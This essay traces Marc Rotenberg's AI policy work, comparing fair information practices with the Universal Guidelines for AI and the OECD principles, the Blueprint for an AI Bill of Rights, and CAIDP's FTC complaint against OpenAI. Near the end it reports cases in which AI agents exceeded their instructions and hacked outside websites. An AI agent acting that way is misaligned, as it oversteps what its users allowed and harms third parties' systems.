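The Guidelines list housing among the areas where automated decisions affect people's lives. Suppose a woman applies to rent a flat. The landlord buys a score from a screening company, whose software combines court records, credit history and past addresses. She gets 41 out of 100, and the landlord turns her down.

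Suppose first that Congress had enacted the 1973 principles for business, as the committee wanted. The company could not hide the existence of its files. She could read hers and see how the company uses it. She could also discover that it contains an eviction case against another woman with the same name, and have that removed. If the company had obtained her old addresses from a phone company that collected them for billing, she could object to the new use. The company would have to make sure its data were reliable enough for judging tenants.

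Even if the file contains no mistakes, her score could be low because she has moved four times in five years and comes from a postcode where many tenants fell behind on rent. The 1973 principles would help her little, since she can see the data but has no right to learn how the software used it to score her.

Under the Guidelines, she could find out that the moves and the postcode had lowered her score, and which company was responsible. The company would have to show that the score predicts whether tenants pay, and that the postcode was not a proxy for race. It should have checked both before selling the product. She could also ask for a person to make the final determination, but how much this protects her depends on the person, since a landlord who rejects her after a glance at the score has arguably made that determination.

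If the Guidelines replaced FIPs, she would lose any express right to have the other woman's eviction removed or to stop the use of her billing addresses. She is best off with both sets of rules, backed by law. The drafters wanted governments to adopt the Guidelines in national law but proposed no damages, penalties or regulator of their own. The 1973 committee, by contrast, had spelled out how people could sue.

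### Harms that no individual can contest

In the Stanford white paper *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, King and Meinhardt (2024) argue that privacy laws built on FIPs cannot deal with harms to society as a whole. AI systems classify large parts of the population at once and can amplify bias against entire groups. They can also draw inferences about people whose data were never in the training set. Constant collection weakens the expectation of privacy, and people cannot reverse that by correcting or deleting their own files. King and Meinhardt add that FIPs assume individuals have as much power as the organisations that hold their data, and that people now deal with too many data collectors to manage.

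That argument was about privacy law and applies less to the Guidelines. Only two of the twelve principles are individual rights. The other ten bind institutions whether or not anyone complains, and a regulator could enforce the fairness or assessment duty for a whole group. EPIC also told the National Science Foundation that assessments must cover societal, economic and political effects, and that institutions should publish the results.

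The drafters called protecting the individual a fundamental goal, and the assessment principle refers only to "benefits" and "risks". The commissioners were more explicit, asking developers to consider the "collective impact on groups and on society at large".

The Guidelines' omissions matter more, because they include neither purpose limitation nor limits on collection, the parts of FIPs that most directly constrain AI development. King and Meinhardt think that these two principles, if regulators enforced them properly, would restrict how much personal information companies could use to train AI, though they doubt that this would be enough. The Guidelines' requirement to establish where data came from does fit their call for more openness about training data. A regulator could learn from it that a company had taken data from somewhere else, but the requirement would not make that a breach.

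### The appeal to the OECD

On 19 November 2018, Rotenberg asked senior officials at the OECD in Paris to endorse the Guidelines. In *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, Rotenberg (2018) called the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines the "most enduring example" of a policy framework that protects rights while promoting economic development. He hoped for something similar on AI, with "red lines" that governments would not cross regardless of the promised benefits. He told the officials that the ban on unitary scoring was perhaps the most important principle, and he quoted a warning by the writer Cathy O'Neil about social credit scores and surveillance in China.

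Rotenberg also had a more direct way to influence the OECD's AI principles. The OECD lists him as a member of the group of more than 50 experts that did preparatory work for them between September 2018 and February 2019. Other members came from governments, trade unions and companies such as IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD's 36 member countries and six others adopted the resulting *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019.

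Some of the OECD's language is close to that of the Universal Guidelines. The OECD asked for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", and for people to be able to challenge a harmful outcome using information on "the factors, and the logic" behind it. Both texts also cover fairness, safety, security and accountability, and the OECD's call for traceable datasets resembles the Guidelines' duty to establish where data came from. EPIC's *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) credits civil society groups with a key role. The shared phrases make that believable, but they do not prove that the words came from Rotenberg, because many experts were involved and both groups could draw on European privacy law.

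The OECD's commitments are weaker. The Guidelines give all individuals a right, while the OECD asks for measures "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. It mentions privacy and data protection as values to respect but does not restate purpose limitation.

When the OECD revised the text in 2024, it replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight" and qualified the duty to explain a decision with "where feasible and useful". It also moved closer to the Guidelines' position on termination by calling for ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. A new reference to "uses outside of intended purpose" concerns misuse of the AI system, not reuse of data, although it sounds like purpose limitation. Neither version prohibits secret profiling or government scoring.

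## The 2022 essay "Fair AI Practices" and the 2023 complaint against OpenAI

On 4 October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out five principles for automated systems. *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Releases Blueprint*, by the law firm Hunton, describes them as non-binding. On 12 October, Rotenberg published "Fair AI Practices" on the blog of Communications of the ACM. This short essay is his most explicit statement that AI rules could follow the path of FIPs.

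Rotenberg had wanted something like the Blueprint for a while. He co-wrote "Next Steps on the AI Bill Of Rights" (November 2021) and "Time to act now on AI Bill of Rights" (July 2022), both listed among his articles in CAIDP's *Commentaries*.

### Two reports, fifty years apart

"Fair AI Practices" opens with a story set in 1973, but Rotenberg doesn't give the year at first, so a reader in 2022 would probably think of AI. A new technology is in wide use, and government agencies wonder whether it should make decisions about Americans. Reporters uncover abuses, academics worry about fairness and Congress holds hearings. A federal agency consults scientists and the public, then publishes a report built around five principles.

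He adds that neither report set out new rights and that both needed other people to act. This was partly a defence of the Blueprint, whose critics he thought were mostly "far off the mark". The comparison is only partly fair, because the HEW committee had told Congress what to enact and how to enforce it, while the White House office had produced what National Law Review's *The White House’s AI Bill of Rights* (2022) calls a best-practice guide for the designers of AI systems.

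Rotenberg printed the two lists of principles one after the other, without pairing them. The table pairs them by content and gives both the Blueprint's official headings and Rotenberg's own labels.

| Official heading | Rotenberg's label | Closest 1973 principle |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and Effective Systems | Safety and Security | Partly the fifth, on reliable data and precautions against misuse |
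| Algorithmic Discrimination Protections | Fairness and Equity | None |
| Data Privacy | Data Protection and Privacy by Design | The third, on new uses of data |
| Notice and Explanation | Transparency and Explainability | The first and second, on secret systems and access to records |
| Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback | Accountability and Human decision-making | Partly the fourth, on correcting a record |

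The 1973 list and the Blueprint match only loosely in content. The 1973 list doesn't address discrimination, and its right to amend a file is different from the Blueprint's right to have a person fix a problem. Both lists have five principles, but this is a coincidence, since the OECD used eight to cover much the same ground as the 1973 list. The two lists do share a structure, which Rotenberg's summary relies on: FIPs allocated "rights and responsibilities" over personal data, and the Blueprint did the same for AI systems.

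His labels make the Blueprint look more like the OECD AI Principles, which he had helped to draft. "Transparency and explainability" is an OECD heading word for word, and "security", "fairness" and "accountability" all appear in other OECD headings. The relabelling matters most for the last principle, which says people should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach someone who can deal with their problem. These protections are useful, but they don't make anyone answerable for the system, which is what accountability means in FIPs.

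The Blueprint does include a weaker form of purpose limitation. Rotenberg quotes its vague promise of "agency over how data about you is used". Under its more detailed guidance, developers should collect data for narrow, identified goals and assess the privacy risks before using the data in a different context. Consent is one possible safeguard for such reuse, whereas the 1973 committee required it. The Universal Guidelines for AI contain even less on purpose limitation.

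### What became of the Blueprint

Rotenberg thought the Blueprint "could well become the foundation of AI policy in the U.S.", though he admitted it was too soon to judge. Congress had set an encouraging precedent by passing the Privacy Act the year after the 1973 report. The essay originally claimed that the report had led "directly" to the Act, but the word "directly" is missing from the version the magazine reprinted in Rotenberg and Roschelle's *Making AI Fair, and How to Use It* (2022).

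Four years later, Congress has not made the Blueprint law. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In March 2026 the Trump administration released its own four-page framework instead of starting from the Blueprint. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) criticises the new framework for neglecting responsibility and accountability. Chilson (2026), in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, defends it as a "term sheet" for negotiations with Congress.

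*When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) ranks it among the most thoughtful frameworks for AI regulation, but treats it as the product of an earlier period. Lawmakers have not passed the general privacy law that Rotenberg had long wanted. Marwick's *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (2026), written just after the November midterm elections, still urged them to make one a priority.

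So far the forecast has been wrong, though the new Congress could still return to the Blueprint. The 1973 report offered Congress specific remedies, and Watergate gave it a reason to act quickly. The Blueprint had neither advantage, and it depended on an administration that lost power.

### The FTC's powers, and EPIC's earlier complaints

Rotenberg also had a way to press for AI rules without waiting for Congress. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the FTC enforces it. In CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), he and his colleagues set out the two tests:

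- A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably.
- A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC can investigate a company and, if it has "reason to believe" that the company is breaking the law, bring an administrative or court case. An advocacy group can file a complaint but cannot make the FTC pursue it.

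EPIC had filed such complaints for years. According to EPIC's news log, *AI and Human Rights*, one about facial recognition at Facebook contributed to the FTC's 2019 settlement with the company. In May 2017, EPIC asked the FTC to investigate Universal Tennis, which used a secret method to score young athletes.

The November 2019 complaint against HireVue, whose software assessed job candidates from video interviews, went further by using AI principles as a standard of conduct. According to Bloomberg Law, EPIC alleged that HireVue acted deceptively by advertising that it did not use facial recognition while collecting facial data in its interviews. EPIC also accused the company of violating the OECD AI Principles and the Guidelines. To support this, the complaint, a copy of which is in the AI Incident Database, alleged among other things that HireVue gave candidates no access to the factors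 and logic behind their scores, had not weighed the benefits of its assessments against the risks, and had not ensured that they were accurate.

An FTC spokeswoman confirmed that the agency had received the complaint and declined to say more. In February 2020 EPIC petitioned the FTC for general rules on AI in commerce.

The FTC was meanwhile acting against AI companies without relying on a published list of AI principles. CAIDP (2023) cites two settlements on its page about the OpenAI case. In 2021, a photo app developer that had allegedly deceived users about facial recognition and about keeping their pictures had to delete the pictures and the models it had built from them. In 2022, a company that had improperly collected children's data had to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. These orders come closer to enforcing the old limits on collecting and reusing data than anything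 in the AI principles.

### The complaint against OpenAI

CAIDP filed its complaint on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most advanced language model. Rotenberg signed it as general counsel. He had also signed an open letter, published the day before by the Future of Life Institute, that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months.

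CAIDP called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". Its main allegations were these:

- **Bias.** OpenAI knew that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes about marginalised groups, and released it anyway.
- **Children.** OpenAI gave no details of any safety checks to protect them.
- **Cybersecurity.** The model could lower the cost of phishing and other attacks.
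- **Deception.** It produced false statements that were more convincing than those of earlier models.
- **Privacy.** ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, had shown some users the private chat histories of others.
- **Transparency.** OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size, training data or training methods.
- **Public safety.** OpenAI had warned of "emergent risky behavior" and sold the product without an independent assessment.

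Much of the evidence came from OpenAI's technical report and its "system card", a document on the model's risks. This helped show that the company knew about the risks, but it weakened the charge of deception. Under Section 5, deception normally concerns what a seller tells customers about a product. A chatbot's wrong answer about history is a product defect, and OpenAI had publicly warned that such answers occurred. CAIDP anticipated this defense, arguing that no other industry could sell a product with so many known dangers and rely on a disclaimer. That argument is reasonable, but it supports a charge of unfairness, for which the FTC would need evidence of substantial injury, and many of the harms CAIDP described were still predictions.

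CAIDP quoted as its standards four of the OECD AI Principles and five of the twelve Guidelines (transparency, fairness, assessment, accuracy and termination). It did not go through them to show how OpenAI had breached each one, as EPIC had done in the HireVue case. It wrote more about the FTC's own guidance, in which the agency had since 2020 asked businesses to make their AI transparent, explainable, fair and empirically sound.

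FIPs are missing from the complaint. Purpose limitation appears only in a summary of the GDPR, which the FTC does not enforce. CAIDP argued that OpenAI seemed to have no legal authority to process Europeans' personal data, but it did not specifically accuse the company of breaching purpose limitation. The nearest thing to an example is an Amazon lawyer's warning to staff, concerning trade secrets, that whatever they typed into ChatGPT might become training data. The complaint cites the Blueprint only once, for a sentence about bias in hiring and credit. Rotenberg had called the Blueprint a possible foundation for American policy less than six months earlier, but in the complaint he relied instead on principles that the United States had formally endorsed.

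CAIDP asked the FTC to:

1. Halt further commercial deployment of GPT models.
2. Require independent assessment before any future release and throughout a system's life.
3. Require OpenAI to comply with the FTC's AI guidance.
4. Set up a public system for reporting incidents.
5. Begin writing baseline rules for the generative AI industry.

The demands for assessment and a halt resemble the duties the Guidelines place on institutions. None of the specific demands would let someone find out what personal data OpenAI had used to train the model, or have a false statement about them corrected.

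### Whether principles can serve as law

CAIDP's argument depends on one provision of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC consider "established public policies" along with other evidence when deciding whether a practice is unfair. CAIDP claimed that the OECD AI Principles and the Guidelines both qualified, and wrote that the FTC "is expected to" consider such policies. The statute, which CAIDP quoted in a footnote, uses the word "may", and its next sentence prohibits the FTC from using public policy as a "primary basis" for finding a practice unfair.

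The OECD AI Principles have the better claim to be established public policy, because the US government endorsed them in 2019. But an OECD recommendation has no legal force, and its wording is loose enough for a company to argue that it complied. More than 300 experts and 70 organisations had endorsed the Guidelines, but no American legislature had. Workforce Bulletin's *EPIC Files Complaint with FTC Regarding AI-Based Facial Scanning Software* had made the same objection to the HireVue complaint. EPIC had been more careful in 2019, when it called the OECD's text "established public policies" and the Guidelines "recommended standards". In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC looks for public policy in formal sources such as statutes and court decisions, which makes CAIDP's broader claim hard to accept.

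The principles could still help as evidence. If governments and experts widely expect an independent assessment before release, a company that skips it will find it harder to show that it took reasonable care. A company could also make the principles binding on itself by promising to follow them, because a company that advertises its compliance and does not comply is deceiving its customers. McGeveran wanted the law to treat P3P policies in much the same way. An FTC attorney interviewed for VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 violates FTC rules, argues AI policy group* similarly said that the agency would apply "bedrock" advertising law however new the product was.

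The 1973 committee had avoided this difficulty by asking Congress to write its code into law. CAIDP was asking the FTC to reach a comparable result without a new statute.

### What the FTC has done since

CAIDP heard nothing at first, and one of its representatives complained to the FTC that the agency had not acknowledged the filing. CAIDP sent more evidence on 10 July 2023. Soon afterwards the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI. CAIDP said that the FTC's investigation document closely followed the issues in its complaint. This suggests that the complaint had some influence, although regulators elsewhere were also worried about ChatGPT by then. In November CAIDP sent the FTC another 37 pages and urged it to move forward.

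The FTC has announced no order against OpenAI in response. EPIC, which Rotenberg had left by then, filed its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* in October 2024. It began by contrasting OpenAI's talk of "safe and beneficial" AI with the secrecy of its models.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) links the news to recent cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and hacked outside websites. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the investigation began that summer and concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts. Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026) reported in October that the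 agency had subpoenaed both companies. The FTC is therefore using the power CAIDP asked it to use, but the recent incidents explain the timing better than the 2023 complaint does.

### Rotenberg's writing in 2025 and 2026

Rotenberg has kept writing about both subjects. In 2025 he published on the new AI convention from the Council of Europe, which also produced Convention 108, and wrote to the *Wall Street Journal* about protecting Americans' data from TikTok's owner.

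Rotenberg's clearest recent statement on privacy rules and AI rules is his January 2026 essay, *Resilience requires clear limits, enforceable governance frameworks and meaningful avenues* (Rotenberg, 2026). In it, he calls principles and best practices "necessary, but insufficient" and writes that experience in data protection and consumer protection shows the need for enforceable rules and institutions that can enforce them. In 2022 he compared two lists of principles, but the lesson he now takes from privacy law is mostly about enforcement. This change is understandable after the Blueprint's fate and the long wait for the FTC.

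He also puts more weight on what he calls contestability, meaning that people can question an automated decision, have errors corrected and obtain redress. He argues that an explanation does little to protect people's rights if nobody can challenge it. Contestability restores the FIPs right of correction, which had no separate principle in the Guidelines, and extends it from records to decisions.

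Rotenberg concedes, though, that individuals "cannot realistically bear the burden" of finding bias and error in complex systems, and wants courts, regulators and ombudspersons to share the work. The HEW committee also doubted that people could contest a "high risk" label alone. King and Meinhardt made a related criticism of privacy laws built on FIPs, and Rotenberg now seems to accept much of it.

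Finally, he wants to ban some uses of AI outright, including mass biometric surveillance in public spaces and social scoring "by governments or private actors". The ban in the Guidelines did not cover private companies. The essay does not call for restoring purpose limitation.
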